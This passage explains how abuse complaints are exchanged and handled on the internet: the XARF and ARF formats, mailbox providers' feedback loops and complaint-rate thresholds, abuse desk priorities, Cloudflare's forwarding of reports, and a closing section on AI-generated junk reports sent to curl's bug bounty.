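  "destination_ip": "198.51.100.7",
  "destination_port": 22,
  "protocol": "tcp",
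  "evidence": [
    {
      "content_type": "text/plain",
      "payload": "RmFpbGVkIHBhc3N3b3JkIGZvciByb290IGZyb20gMjAzLjAuMTEzLjI1",
      "description": "Line from the bakery's server log",
      "size": 42
    }
  ]
}
```

The data model in *xarf-rs 0.1.3*, a Rust implementation of XARF, lists eight of these fields as compulsory in every report: the version, the report's own ID, the timestamp, the reporter, the sender, the source identifier, the category and the type. The report's ID, which ARF has no field for, lets both sides refer to the same complaint later.

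"Reporter" and "sender" are the same company in most published examples. They differ when one company files reports for another, as the security company does here. The desk then knows both who was harmed and who sent the report.

The source identifier is usually the IP address the abuse came from, and the source port is included for the same reason as in ARF. "Destination" is the bakery's end of the connection, and port 22 is the usual port for SSH.

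The time of the complaint and the time of the attack are easy to confuse in a XARF report. The XARF project's Python library fills in the timestamp when it creates a report, so that field gives the time of the complaint. The time of the attack, which the host needs to identify the customer, belongs in "first_seen". In the library's own example, omitting "first_seen" produces only a warning.

The evidence item has a content type, which tells software how to open it, and a payload, which is the evidence itself, encoded as plain text in base64. The payload above decodes to "Failed password for root from 203.0.113.25". A description, a size and a hash are optional, and the example leaves out the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which the receiver can recompute to see whether the file has changed. Like ARF's copy of the spam, the hash can't show that the log was genuine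 in the first place.

There are seven categories. The XARF project's C# library explains what they cover:

| Category | What people report under it |
| --- | --- |
| messaging | Spam, phishing emails, attempts to manipulate people |
| connection | Floods of traffic, port scans, password guessing |
| content | Phishing pages, malware, defaced websites, fraud |
| infrastructure | Hacked machines and botnets (networks of them) |
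| copyright | Copyright complaints, file sharing |
| vulnerability | Known security flaws, badly configured servers |
| reputation | Threat intelligence, blocklist entries |

They are divided into 32 types, such as spam and login_attack, each with its own fields. For example, a report on a flood of traffic can include how long it lasted and how many packets arrived, and a spam report can include the sender's address.

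XARF has a broader scope than ARF but is less strict about evidence. An ARF report is invalid without at least the header of the offending message. In XARF 4, evidence is only a recommended field, so a report that contains only an accusation can pass the standard check. Receivers can turn on a strict mode that makes the recommended fields compulsory, but they would then reject reports that follow only the basic rules. The recommended fields also include a confidence score from 0 to 1, which reporters assign themselves and nobody checks.

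The two formats also treat unrecognized content differently. ARF has a type called "other" and tells software to ignore anything it doesn't recognize. In its standard mode, XARF 4 allows unknown fields with a warning but rejects any category or type outside its lists. *xarf-rs 0.1.4*, a later version of the Rust library by a developer who uses the name wiggels, stores the official schemas inside the program, as does the Python library. If the project adds a type, software with the older schemas will reject reports that use it until someone updates the program. Anyone may propose a new type, which is presumably how XARF would come to cover a complaint about an AI agent that fitted none of the existing 32.

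### Who uses XARF

It is much easier to find out what an XARF report contains than how many people send one. The boldest claims about the format's use come from Abusix, which helped develop it and sells AbuseHQ, a product that processes abuse reports. In *XARF*, Abusix calls the format "the industry standard" for sharing network abuse reports. In *Introduction*, it says that several government response teams, large Internet providers, large cloud hosts and universities have adopted the format, but names none of them.

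Abusix also says there that it needs more than 500 parsers, programs that each read one report layout, to serve its customers. Outsiders can't check the number, but Abusix is describing its own product and is in a good position to know. If the number is roughly right, it weakens the claim about the industry standard, because a company that received most of its reports in one format would not need 500 parsers. Abusix offers the figure as proof that the field is disorganised.

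Repetition can make the claim that XARF is an industry standard look better supported than it is. *Reporting abuse with XARF* (2024), from the email company Mindbaz, describes XARF in nearly the same words as Abusix, including that it began as a community initiative and became the industry standard. The trade publication Domain Name Wire also called it an industry-standard format, in an article about a service that produces XARF reports. Neither gives any figures. The word "standard" fits ARF better, since the IETF reviewed and published it. The IETF also has its own competitor to XARF, IODEF, which covers security incidents in general. IODEF began in XML, an older and wordier notation than JSON, and *JSON-IODEF* (2020) provides a JSON version. Abusix argues that XARF requires only the minimum a desk needs, while formats for investigating attacks in depth require far more.

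The best evidence that XARF is used outside Abusix is the service Domain Name Wire was writing about, the DNS Abuse Institute's *NetBeacon*. It launched in 2022 to pass complaints about phishing, malware, botnets and spam to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. A reporter fills in one form, and NetBeacon adds information from other databases and finds the right registrar. Each registrar chooses whether to receive reports in XARF or in a human-readable format, and a registrar who tried the service for InternetNews.me found the same choice in the settings. Some registrars presumably take XARF, but the human-readable option suggests that the institute expected many to have no software for it.

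Abusix also has a web form that turns a person's answers into XARF and sends the report to the right abuse desk. This is the sort of button Vesely had in mind, but its use doesn't show how many desks can read the reports.

Downloads of the official software are only weak evidence of how widely XARF is used. Version 1.1.0 of the C# library, released on 24 June 2026, had 108 downloads by July, and no other package on the same site depended on it. But the library was new, and abuse desks may well prefer other languages. The Rust version by wiggels is a somewhat better sign of interest, because someone outside the project wrote it and tested it against the official samples.

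XARF works, its software is maintained, and some organisations send reports in it. However, there is no public evidence that it is used for a large share of abuse reports, and no large provider has publicly said that it requires it.

Palet Martínez, who proposed the stricter mailbox tests at APNIC and RIPE, has wanted to change that for years. In January 2020 he suggested using his RIPE proposal to make XARF compulsory for abuse reports. Vegoda (2020), in *working in new version of 2019-04 (Validation of "abuse-mailbox")*, agreed that structured data was exactly right for abuse reports but thought email was becoming less useful every year and was a poor thing to build on. The proposal failed.

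Since then many providers have replaced email reporting with web forms, which suit XARF no better. In July 2026 a participant opened a discussion in RIPE's security working group under the title *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*. The participant wrote that more and more providers answer emailed reports with an automatic message saying that nobody reads the mailbox and that reporters should fill in a web form. Some of these forms accept reports of only certain kinds of abuse, and others have more than twenty fields. They also make automatic reports useless, including those in XARF.

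Palet Martínez (2026), in *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*, still objected to a different form for every operator. He said again that he would accept a rule requiring something like XARF, which he said open-source reporting tools support well, and added that he had never insisted on email as long as everyone used the same protocol. Michele Neylon, who runs the hosting company Blacknight, answered that companies need the right tools to handle reports properly and that email is often not the best one.

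Their positions are closer than they sound, because a provider could offer both a form for people like Ana and a web address where programs deliver XARF, with both feeding the same queue. The two would collect nearly the same information. ZAP-Hosting, for example, asks reporters for the location of the abuse, a timestamp in UTC, a description, and evidence such as logs or a full email with headers, and XARF has a field for each of these. But a provider lacks a reason to add the XARF address, since it would save the most work for the companies sending the reports. In August, *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored* (srs, 2026) described the practice that seemed to be emerging instead, in which providers prefer a web form and process emailed reports on a best-effort basis, and more than one probably processes only the form.

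## Feedback loops between mailbox providers and senders

While hosting companies push strangers towards web forms, companies that send bulk mail sign up to receive complaints by email. The complaints come through feedback loops run by mailbox providers, the companies that host people's inboxes, such as Gmail or Yahoo.

### What happens after someone presses "Report spam"

The florist whose address the pill spammer forged also sends a real newsletter through a mail-sending company that serves many small shops. Ana once bought a bouquet from the florist. Two years later the newsletter turns up in her inbox. She doesn't remember signing up for it, so she presses "Report spam".

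A mailbox provider uses a spam complaint to adjust its own filter, then works out who else should receive it. *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) describes two identifiers that are hard to forge: the IP address of the computer that handed over the message and the domain in the message's DKIM signature. If either belongs to an enrolled sender, software sends that sender an ARF report. The report goes out almost at once because no person reviews the complaint first.

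The mail-sending company now has to find out who complained and which customer's newsletter it was. This may not be obvious from the report, because some mailbox providers delete the recipient's address. Falk therefore recommends identifying the customer and recipient in every message before it goes out, for instance in the Message-ID, a label in the email's header. The ID `esp-423-27-42460@example.com` stands for customer 423, campaign 27 and recipient 42460. Software reads the numbers and stops mail to Ana. If this software is awkward to connect to the system that sends the newsletters, it can record a fake bounce for her address, because that system already stops mailing addresses that bounce.

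One complaint is weak evidence against the florist, so the company counts complaints by customer, mailing list and campaign. A spike from new subscribers may mean that a customer got its addresses in a dubious way, while a spike from old subscribers may only mean that one mailing annoyed them. Falk notes that the vast majority of reports at such a company are often about a very small number of customers, and that staff soon memorize their customer numbers.

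An Internet provider counts complaints by customer or IP address instead. A sudden rise suggests that a spammer has signed up or that a criminal has taken over a customer's machine. The raw count can mislead because ten complaints a day would be alarming for some customers but normal for one that sends 300,000 emails a month.

Usually nobody writes to Ana, and the two companies rarely tell each other what they did. They also never decide whether the florist did anything wrong. For feedback loops, Falk defines spam as any message the recipient chooses to complain about, whatever the sender intended. This saves a great deal of work because nobody has to weigh evidence or hear the florist's side before removing one address from a list.

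Mailbox providers run feedback loops because senders who act on complaints send them less unwanted mail, and the providers' own staff don't have to pursue senders. If a sender ignores the reports, the provider may treat them as sufficient warning and start blocking the sender's mail.

### AOL's first loop, and how senders enrol

AOL ran the first feedback loop, called "scomp". It is usually dated to 2003, although Falk wrote in 2011 that such loops had existed for more than a decade. AOL sent a copy of the offending message and left the sender to work out who had complained. This was enough while AOL ran the only loop. As other mailbox providers started loops, they wanted to add information for people and for software, which led to ARF. AOL switched its reports to ARF in 2008, and by 2011 nearly all loops used it.

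At first only Internet and mailbox providers could join feedback loops, and they used the reports to find hijacked machines and fraudulent accounts. Bulk senders joined later, and their concerns soon dominated discussions at MAAWG. Falk's document, RFC 6449, began as a MAAWG paper in 2010, and the IETF published it for information, not as a standard. Virus Bulletin's *IETF expedites publication of RFC describing feedback loop recommendations* (2011) reports that the IETF hurried it through so that it came out shortly before Falk's death.

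Mailbox providers need to be careful about whom they enrol in feedback loops, because each report can contain the address of a real person who reads their mail. Falk warns that spammers try to collect these addresses by applying for loops on networks that aren't theirs, and says the mailbox provider is responsible for keeping spammers out.

Yahoo, for example, checks that a sender controls a domain before sending it reports. The sender opens an account, adds its domain, proves that it controls the domain and then enrols it. According to Egressif, a company that publishes guides for senders, the sender proves control by adding a text record to the domain's public settings. Yahoo's *FAQs* add that the sender must also enter a code that Yahoo sends to the address where the reports will go. Yahoo introduced this system in 2024 and did not carry over old enrolments, so anyone who had not signed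 up again by 1 August stopped getting reports.

When RFC 6449 came out, people still disagreed about whether mailbox providers should send loop reports to companies that never asked for them, and MAAWG took no side. A company may not know it has a spam problem until the complaints start. But if its contracts commit it to cutting off customers after a certain number of complaints, it might have to cut off previously trouble-free customers only because a new source of complaints had appeared. Falk says that anyone sending unrequested reports should try to contact the company first.

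### The complaint rate and its denominator

A sender with a million subscribers will get more complaints than one with a thousand, so both sides look at a rate:

complaint rate = complaints received in a period ÷ messages delivered to that mailbox provider in the same period

In Falk's glossary, a message counts as delivered once the receiving mail server accepts it, even if a filter then puts it in the spam folder. But people rarely complain about messages in the spam folder, where there is generally no "Report spam" button. Mailbox providers therefore tend to calculate the complaint rate by dividing by the number of messages that reached the inbox, rather than all delivered messages.

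Suppose a sender with a bad reputation mails 10,000 people at one mailbox provider, 500 of the messages reach the inbox, and ten people complain. The first two rows below are Falk's example. The third is an illustration in which only 200 of the 500 messages went to people who actively use their mailboxes.

| Messages counted | Number | Rate for ten complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All messages accepted | 10,000 | 0.1% |
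| Messages in the inbox | 500 | 2% |
| Messages in the inboxes of active users | 200 | 5% |

The sender sees an acceptable complaint rate of 0.1%, but the mailbox provider sees 2%, which Falk considers probable grounds for immediate blocking. Gmail's method is closest to the one in the third row. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, the guide to the website where senders see their figures, says the rate covers messages delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients but doesn't define "engaged". The rate includes only mail with a valid DKIM signature.

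Because the spam rate leaves out mail delivered to the spam folder, it can improve when a sender's situation gets worse. If Gmail starts filtering nearly all of the sender's mail, hardly anyone is left to complain, and the rate falls. Google's troubleshooting help for senders covers the case of a high spam rate that suddenly drops to zero.

Timing also distorts the complaint rate. A sender who mails from Monday to Friday may get complaints on Saturday from people catching up on the week, and divide them by the almost zero messages sent that day. Falk mentions rates well over 100%. A third source of error is that one mailbox provider may handle mail for many domains. Yahoo sends reports for AOL and thousands of other domains, so a sender who counts all of Yahoo's complaints but only the messages to yahoo.com addresses will get a rate that is too high.

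### What the big mailbox providers tolerate

Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, senders to personal Gmail accounts should keep their spam rate, which Google calculates daily, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. These limits matter most to bulk senders, who send close to 5,000 messages or more to such accounts within 24 hours. A company that does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

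A few complaints can produce these rates. If 5,000 messages all reach the inbox, five complaints make 0.1% and fifteen make 0.3%. If only 500 of them do, two complaints exceed the upper limit.

A spam rate above 0.1% harms delivery to the inbox, and the harm grows at 0.3%. Above 0.3%, bulk senders also lose access to mitigation, Google's help for senders whose mail isn't getting through, until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. emailexpert's *Gmail’s 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target* describes 0.3% as the point where Gmail begins rejecting or junking mail. However, Google's own table of penalties lists rejection for technical faults such as missing authentication, and only the loss of mitigation for a high spam rate. emailexpert also reports that Gmail's tools now warn senders as soon as they pass 0.1%, a level that many had treated as acceptable.

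Yahoo uses the same figures, recommending a maximum of 0.1% and enforcing at 0.3%, according to Twilio's *Senders Gain Access to More Data with Yahoo ‘Insights’*. Resend, another company that sends mail for businesses, notes that Yahoo applies the 0.3% limit to all senders and also counts only inbox mail. Yahoo says it may defer mail from domains with a high complaint rate, refusing it temporarily so that the sending server has to retry. It reviews mail continuously and doesn't publish the period it uses.

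Microsoft's Smart Network Data Services (SNDS) shows complaint rates, hits on trap addresses and a colour-coded result from its spam filter, for senders to interpret. In a 2026 guide, EmailVerify, which sells tools to senders, says most teams struggle to read such dashboards. One of the guide's sample questions is how serious a yellow result is.

### Individual reports, totals, and mail that carries its own complaint address

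Mailbox providers differ more in what they tell senders than in what they tolerate.

| | What the sender gets | How the sender is identified | Can the sender stop mailing Ana? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo | A report on each complaint, plus overall figures | Signing domain | Yes |
| Microsoft | A report on each complaint, plus overall figures | IP address | Yes, if it can work out who she is |
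| Gmail | Percentages for each campaign or customer | Signing domain | No |
| Apple | Nothing | | No |
| RFC 9477 | A report on each complaint | Signing domain | Yes |

Yahoo sends individual reports so that senders can leave complainers out of further campaigns, according to its *Complaint Feedback Loop*. Each report includes the full header and body of the message. Yahoo has since added aggregate data, and *Yahoo Sender Hub introduces new tools*, on the trade site EmailKarma, lists delivery counts, complaint rates and trends.

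Gmail never shows senders who complained. To use Google's *Feedback Loop*, a sender adds a header called Feedback-ID, containing up to three labels of its choice and a fixed name for the sender. The florist's mail-sending company might use one label for the newsletter issue and another for the florist. If an unusually high share of the messages with a label draws complaints, Google shows the percentage for that label. The messages must carry the signature of a domain that the sender controls, so that nobody else can use the sender's labels.

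Google protects people who complain by showing a label only once it has a certain number of messages and separate complaints. It also tells senders not to use a different label in every message, because a sender could then tell from the totals who complained. For the same reason, Google's dashboards may leave out data on days when a sender's volume is low.

Gmail's totals are enough for a mail-sending company to find a bad customer. Amazon's mail service, for example, adds the Feedback-ID header itself and includes the customer's account in it, according to AWS. But the totals don't help the florist, who would be happy to stop writing to Ana but can't see that she complained. Google partly makes up for this by requiring bulk senders to include one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, so that people who only want a newsletter to stop can tell the sender.

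Besides protecting privacy, totals guard against list washing, in which a dishonest sender uses individual reports to remove the few people who complain and keeps mailing everyone else on a bought list. This lowers the complaint rate even though the sender behaves no better. A sender who sees only Gmail's percentages has to change something about the mailing to lower the rate.

A third design tries to remove the need for enrolment. Benecke (2023), in *Complaint Feedback Loop Address Header*, proposes that each message carry its own address for complaints. Benecke works for CleverReach, an email marketing company, and argues that signing up by hand with every mailbox provider takes senders too much time and that smaller mailbox providers can't manage a sign-up process at all. The proposal became RFC 9477, an experiment that did not go through the IETF's approval process. The florist's newsletter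 would contain a line like this:

`CFBL-Address: complaints@shop-mailer.example; report=arf`

When a recipient reports a message as spam, the mailbox provider reads the complaint address in the message's CFBL-Address header and sends a report to it. Senders can request XARF reports by adding "xarf" at the end of the header, but they must also accept ARF. The header counts only if a valid DKIM signature covers it, so a spammer can't add it to a message in transit. If the complaint address belongs to a mail-sending company and the From address belongs to its client, the message normally needs signatures from both domains, which shows that both owners agree on who receives complaints. The report must also be signed, and the sender must discard it if it isn't.

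To protect privacy, Benecke also lets a mailbox provider strip everything from a report except the Message-ID and an optional Feedback-ID. The sender can look these up in its own records, while anyone else sees only a string of characters. Benecke recommends computing part of the string with a secret key, so that attackers can't guess valid values and send false reports to get people unsubscribed or their accounts suspended.

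Falk's rules let a mailbox provider decide whom to admit to its feedback loop, but Benecke's let anyone who controls a domain ask for reports. That includes spammers, who would learn from each report that somebody reads the mailbox. Benecke recognises this weakness and leaves precautions to the mailbox provider. If the provider has to vet domains before sending reports, it must again do some of the work that the header was meant to save.

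Benecke's test for the experiment was that a leading mailbox provider and at least two senders should be using the header within two years. That period ended in September 2025, and no leading mailbox provider has announced that it uses the header. The page where Benecke collects feedback had no open issues in April 2025 and had not changed since publication, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *RFC 9477*. There is some interest among senders. In *Add support for automated CFBL management*, posted on the support site of the forum software XenForo, Kirby asked for the feature because handling complaints by hand was too much work.

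### Where loops fail

Kirby's forum was getting spam complaints about emails its users had requested. Falk explains that people forget what they signed up for, or find the spam button easier and more trustworthy than an unfamiliar unsubscribe link. Benecke describes someone who sends friends an invitation that one of them marks as spam, and warns that a system too quick to suspend accounts could lock the sender out of their own email. A complaint through a feedback loop is good evidence that someone didn't want a message, but poor evidence of abuse by the sender. It justifies taking the recipient off a mailing list, but usually not closing the sender's account.

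Redaction causes the opposite problem, because the sender may believe the complaint but be unable to act on it. A small sender who gets a report without Ana's address might find her by comparing the subject and times with its server's logs, but Falk calls this painful and worth doing only in exceptional cases. Large senders get around redaction with coded identifiers, which Falk recommends placing where mailbox providers are "unlikely" to remove them. Redaction therefore hides Ana from outsiders who see the report and from senders who didn't prepare, but not from a company that set up codes in advance.

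Apple doesn't report complaints to senders, according to OneSignal's *Email deliverability insights*, so a sender's statistics show zero complaints from Apple however many people complain. Company mail systems generally don't return complaints either, and may block the sender instead. Yahoo sends reports to whoever enrolled the signing domain and no longer offers loops based on IP addresses. This is a problem for hosting companies, which know their own IP addresses but don't control most of the domains their customers use. If a criminal breaks into a customer's server and sends pill advertisements from it, the host may get no report however many Yahoo users mark them as spam, even though the early loops were meant to find hijacked machines.

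Cost has become another barrier for senders. Validity, a company that runs feedback loops for many mailbox providers, began charging senders for individual reports in 2023. In 2011, Falk had told senders to treat a sign-up form that asked for a credit card as a scam.

### M3AAWG's advice to senders

M3AAWG (2017) advises mail-sending companies on handling these complaints. It sets the same 0.1% ceiling on the complaint rate as Google, but warns against relying on the percentage, because a low rate may only mean that the mail is going to the spam folder. It therefore advises acting quickly on a high rate, before filtering lowers it.

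The guide attaches more weight to a complaint that took more effort. Someone who writes to the sender directly had to find out who the sender was, and often explains why the unsubscribe link or the spam button wasn't enough. Complaints from trusted sources, such as the operators of blocklists, deserve a faster route to senior staff. (The guide calls its list of complaint types "descending" in priority and puts button reports first, but the explanations run the other way.)

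A company should answer direct complaints within 24 hours or one working day, even if it has only begun investigating. According to M3AAWG, a reply that describes what the company is looking into shows that it is doing more than list washing. The company needs to find out from its customer where and when each address joined the list, since many people who complain have forgotten signing up. It should also check that the unsubscribe link works and that the complainant didn't get more mail than they agreed to.

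M3AAWG advises senders to switch off some spam filtering on the abuse mailbox, because the filter may discard reports that contain copies of spam. It also advises against automatic replies saying that nobody reads the mailbox. Spammers set up mailboxes like that, it says, and honest companies should not look like spammers.

Some customers learn the thresholds and stay just under them, or hope that each complaint will go to someone who doesn't know about the last one. M3AAWG therefore recommends that the company record every issue, its severity and its outcome, and share the record with the customer along with specific written requirements. If the customer doesn't improve, the company should end the contract, even if the customer pays on time. A bad customer takes up staff time, leads to refunds for other customers whose mail no longer arrives, and damages the company's reputation with mailbox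 providers, which takes months to repair. Sales staff are likely to object because they could lose commission, so M3AAWG advises agreeing the steps towards dismissal with them in writing before a particular case comes up.

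## How an abuse desk sorts and acts on reports

Feedback loops work without anyone deciding who was right, but the hosting company that got Ana's complaint about the pill advertisement has to decide, because its customer may lose a server over it. MAAWG's *Abuse Desk Common Practices* describes how desks made these decisions in 2007. Two editors, from AOL and the cable company Charter, compiled it from discussions at three members' meetings. It records members' habits and preferences and sets no rules, because what works best often depends on the network. Its figures are rough shares, such as "approximately two-thirds", with no count of the members who voted.

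### Which reports come first

Abuse desks rarely have enough staff for the thousands of complaints that can arrive in a day, so they sort them by type. Most MAAWG members ranked threats to life first, such as a bomb threat against a call centre or an email from a runaway. Police requests came second, followed by requests from the company's own lawyers, who may need customer records for a court case. Malicious activity, including phishing, malware and floods of traffic, was fourth, and spam was fifth. Port scans, in which one computer probes another for ways in, came last because most members thought they had better uses for their time, even though a scan may precede an attack.

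Ana's report is therefore in the fifth of six groups, but the four groups above it are usually small, and Internet providers spent most of their time on spam.

Most emergencies come in by phone. MAAWG suggests that the ticket system, which gives each complaint a numbered record, flag words that point to an emergency, in case the sender doesn't know the right channel. Desks should also keep mobile numbers for the company's lawyers and their deputies, who may have to advise at short notice on releasing confidential information.

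### Acknowledgements, evidence and private routes

MAAWG's members were evenly split on whether to acknowledge complaints automatically. Supporters said an automatic reply could explain what evidence the desk needs, give the reporter a tracking number, and reduce phone calls and repeat complaints. About half of the opponents could accept one automatic reply per reporter per day. That limit would also curb the endless exchanges between mail robots that Crocker feared. Some opponents saw no need to correspond with reporters at all.

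Members agreed more on how to get usable evidence from the public. Most preferred a spam button to lessons on headers, since people only have to click it. The button also saves the desk time, because its reports arrive in ARF, while a person has to review anything else. Members also wanted to press the makers of mail programs to make headers easier to handle. A few still hoped that instructions with examples would work. One would have returned incomplete complaints with directions for resending them, which would leave Ana to do the work.

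About two thirds of the members thought the best way to manage priorities was to approach trusted reporters, such as other Internet providers and the police, and give them a private contact for serious problems. They could share these contacts through a database like MAAWG's own, which is easier to keep current than a personal list when people change jobs. The remaining third preferred special mailboxes that only the police would know about. Ana would have access to neither, so her report would join the public queue however good her evidence was.

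Desks also hear from senders whose mail they block. The overwhelming majority of members favoured unblocking anyone who asked, because a sender who hadn't fixed the problem would soon be blocked again. This saves inexperienced staff from a difficult judgement. Some members would keep a history of each sender and respond more slowly every time the same one came back. Unblocking on request works because a mistake does little harm and the block returns automatically. Suspending a shopkeeper's server by mistake does much more harm.

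Abuse work is "generally a thankless task", and MAAWG asked its members how to keep staff positive. Two answers got equal votes: keeping people informed, with honest feedback and generous praise, and involving them in decisions, then backing those decisions when angry customers attack them. To help staff develop their careers, members recommended training them for the job they want next and rotating them through different tasks, which also brings in new ideas. One semi-serious suggestion was to have the chief executive work the queue for a week, to show managers what happens when a desk is short of people.

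### M3AAWG's guidance for hosting companies

M3AAWG (2015) wrote separate guidance for hosting and cloud companies with the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, another industry group. The two groups often use the word "must" in the guidance, but they accept that not every host will adopt all of it. M3AAWG's *Best Practices* still lists the March 2015 version, alongside newer documents on related subjects such as taking down objectionable content.

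Much of the guidance concerns what a host should do before anyone complains. The host should approve new accounts before activating them, contact suspicious applicants personally, and keep records of accounts it has closed for fraud. If possible, it should score applicants for fraud risk and automatically reject those with bad scores. New customers should start with tight limits, and only those who have stayed more than a year and respond to the host's messages should get wider access.

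The contract should require customers to keep their software up to date, since old software is a main cause of break-ins, and to report any break-in to the host. The host can then act against a careless customer without having to show that they meant harm.

On acknowledgement, M3AAWG takes the side that only half of the members took in 2007. Hosts must acknowledge reports, and each reply should contain the original complaint and a ticket number. Companies that send reports in bulk can have a "quiet" address that doesn't reply. The guidance then ranks complaints in five levels:

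| Level | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | Child exploitation, theft of the host's own data |
| High | Machines that control botnets, floods of traffic |
| Medium | Phishing pages, malware, password guessing |
| Low | Spam |
| Very low | Defaced websites, port scans, spam in comments |

Copyright complaints tend to be high or medium priority in North America, where a host has to deal with them to keep its legal protection, and may be lower in Europe. The desk should also adjust priority to the scale of the problem, so a massive spam campaign may outrank a dormant botnet.

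For an ordinary problem customer, the desk first checks that the complaint is valid. It then sends the customer instructions for fixing the problem and the contract terms they may have broken, and gives them time to respond. Once it has confirmed that the problem is gone, it closes the case and, if necessary, tells the reporter. M3AAWG asks for a prompt response but sets no deadline in hours, though its later advice to mail-sending companies does. Michele Neylon's hosting company, Blacknight, recommends a similar sequence in its slides for a RIPE meeting. That sequence comes from the anti-malware group StopBadware and ends with tracking and reviewing cases.

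If the customer doesn't respond, the host should be able to suspend all or part of the service. It might replace a web page with a notice telling the owner to get in touch, or temporarily block a repeat spammer from sending mail. If the abuse continues, the host must end the contract. M3AAWG suggests weighing the number and type of offences and how quickly the customer fixed them, but also the size of the account and its level of service, which have nothing to do with the harm done. A customer whose contract is ended gets time to retrieve their data, but someone who opened an account fraudulently gets neither the data nor any warning, because a warning would let them prepare.

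### When the company only passes complaints on

These steps assume that the company receiving the complaint can remove the harm. Suppose the pill advertisement links to a fake pharmacy. Ana looks up the website's IP address and finds Cloudflare, a company that stands between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and absorb attacks. About a fifth of the web is behind its network, according to Paine's post on the company's blog, *Innovating to address streaming abuse*. Cloudflare usually doesn't store the website, so it can't delete it. It also hides the real host's address, because an attacker who knew it could attack the host directly.

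At first, Cloudflare gave the host's address to anyone who reported a copyright violation. Attackers soon began reporting fake violations to get the address, according to the company's chief executive (Prince, *Anonymity and Abuse Reports*, 2017). Cloudflare then began forwarding complaints, with the reporter's contact details, to the host and the website's owner so that the parties could settle the matter themselves. Prince's standard was that Cloudflare's existence should make it neither harder nor easier to report abuse.

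Forwarding a report to the owner is sensible when the owner is a large forum that hasn't noticed one member's threats, but dangerous when the owner is the culprit. ProPublica's *How Cloudflare Helps Serve Up Hate on the Web* reported that the names and email addresses of people who complained about The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, ended up with its operators. One complainant, Scott Ernest, got about two dozen harassing emails and phone calls. Cloudflare's form did say that it would notify the site's owner, but most of the people ProPublica reached hadn't realised this.

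Accounts differ on how the reporters' names reached site owners. Since 2014 Cloudflare had sent complaints about violent threats and child sexual abuse only to the host, and Prince assumed that some hosts had passed them on to the owner. According to ProPublica's *Internet company does business with hate sites alters complaint policies*, the people it wrote about had filed general complaints, which Cloudflare's own policy was to send to the owner. Cloudflare responded by letting reporters withhold their contact details, but at first only for complaints about threats and child abuse material, so the change would not have covered general complaints.

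Cloudflare still forwards complaints to the website's operator and the host, and gives the host the site's real IP address so that it can find the content. For some categories, according to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, the reporter can ask it not to forward the complaint to the operator. Copyright and trademark reports can't be anonymous. According to Cloudflare's *Submit an abuse report*, it may also send full reports, including the reporter's contact details, comments and evidence, to a few customers with their own abuse-handling programmes, whatever the reporter chose. The page doesn't name those customers, so someone relying on anonymity would be safer giving a disposable email address.

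Anonymous reporting also has drawbacks for honest customers. Prince expected it to help people harass them with false reports and to make it harder for a responsible site owner to ask a reporter for more information.

Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* asks customers to answer a report within 24 hours, and Cloudflare may block the content or suspend the account of those who don't. In some cases Cloudflare also acts itself, by putting a warning in front of phishing pages and removing content it stores that breaks its rules.

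### Noise in the queue

In 2007 an operator on NANOG's mailing list guessed that 98% of the mail to the company's abuse mailbox was spam, though a real incident occasionally turned up in it. In *Best practices for abuse@ mailbox and network abuse complaint handling?*, Ramasubramanian (2007) suggested filtering the obvious junk into a separate folder that staff could look through before deleting.

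Genuine complaints can overwhelm a desk too. Prince wrote that firms hunting for pirated material often sent hundreds of reports about the same item, and that copyright made up 83% of Cloudflare's reports in one week. To handle duplicates, M3AAWG recommends a searchable ticket system, so that staff can group all the reports on one incident and deal with them together. This is better than keeping the first report and deleting the rest, because a later report may contain a log that the others lack.

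The second half of 2025 brought Cloudflare these reports about content stored on its own servers:

| Type of report | Received | Acted on | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 258,592 | 177,864 | 69% |
| Copyright | 121,681 | 67,941 | 56% |
| Trademark | 23,280 | 3,969 | 17% |
| Threats | 176 | 7 | 4% |

The total received excludes spam, and "acted on" includes cases that the customer dealt with. Some of the remaining reports were incomplete or invalid, and others concerned content that Cloudflare had already dealt with. The trademark share is low partly because Cloudflare counted many trademark reports as phishing.

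Software resolved 89% of the phishing reports, up from 62% in the first half of the year, and typically took less than an hour. For reports that software didn't handle, the median time was 154 hours, more than six days, including the time customers get to respond. Phishing suits automation because a valid report needs only the domain and the exact link, according to Cloudflare's *Complaint types*, and the desk can check the page itself. Reports of threats are harder to automate because whether a message is a threat usually depends on who wrote it to whom.

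Cloudflare received 840 objections to its phishing decisions, a tiny number compared with the cases it acted on. The low number is weak evidence that the decisions were accurate, since real phishers have little reason to object and innocent customers may not bother.

### AI-written reports in 2025 and 2026

Paine writes that large language models make it easy to produce large numbers of poor or even malicious abuse reports, but gives no figures. Far more detail is available about curl, a free program for moving data over the Internet that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers receive reports of security flaws in their own code, so they have no customer to investigate, but like an abuse desk, they must read what strangers send and decide whether it is true.

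Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk by curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg. In May 2025, someone sent curl a convincing report with sample code and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. The supposedly flawed function didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg spent far too long on the report. He estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

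At the time curl paid for flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg suspected that people labelled every report critical because they wanted the money. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 because there was too much junk. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* likewise reports that the payments had encouraged abuse and that invalid reports were overwhelming the team.

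Ending the payments doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In early February, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. From about March, the junk gave way to what Stenberg calls "high quality chaos". By May, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025, and the reports were far better than before. Better AI tools are the most likely explanation for the improvement, and people were evidently willing to send reports without being paid.

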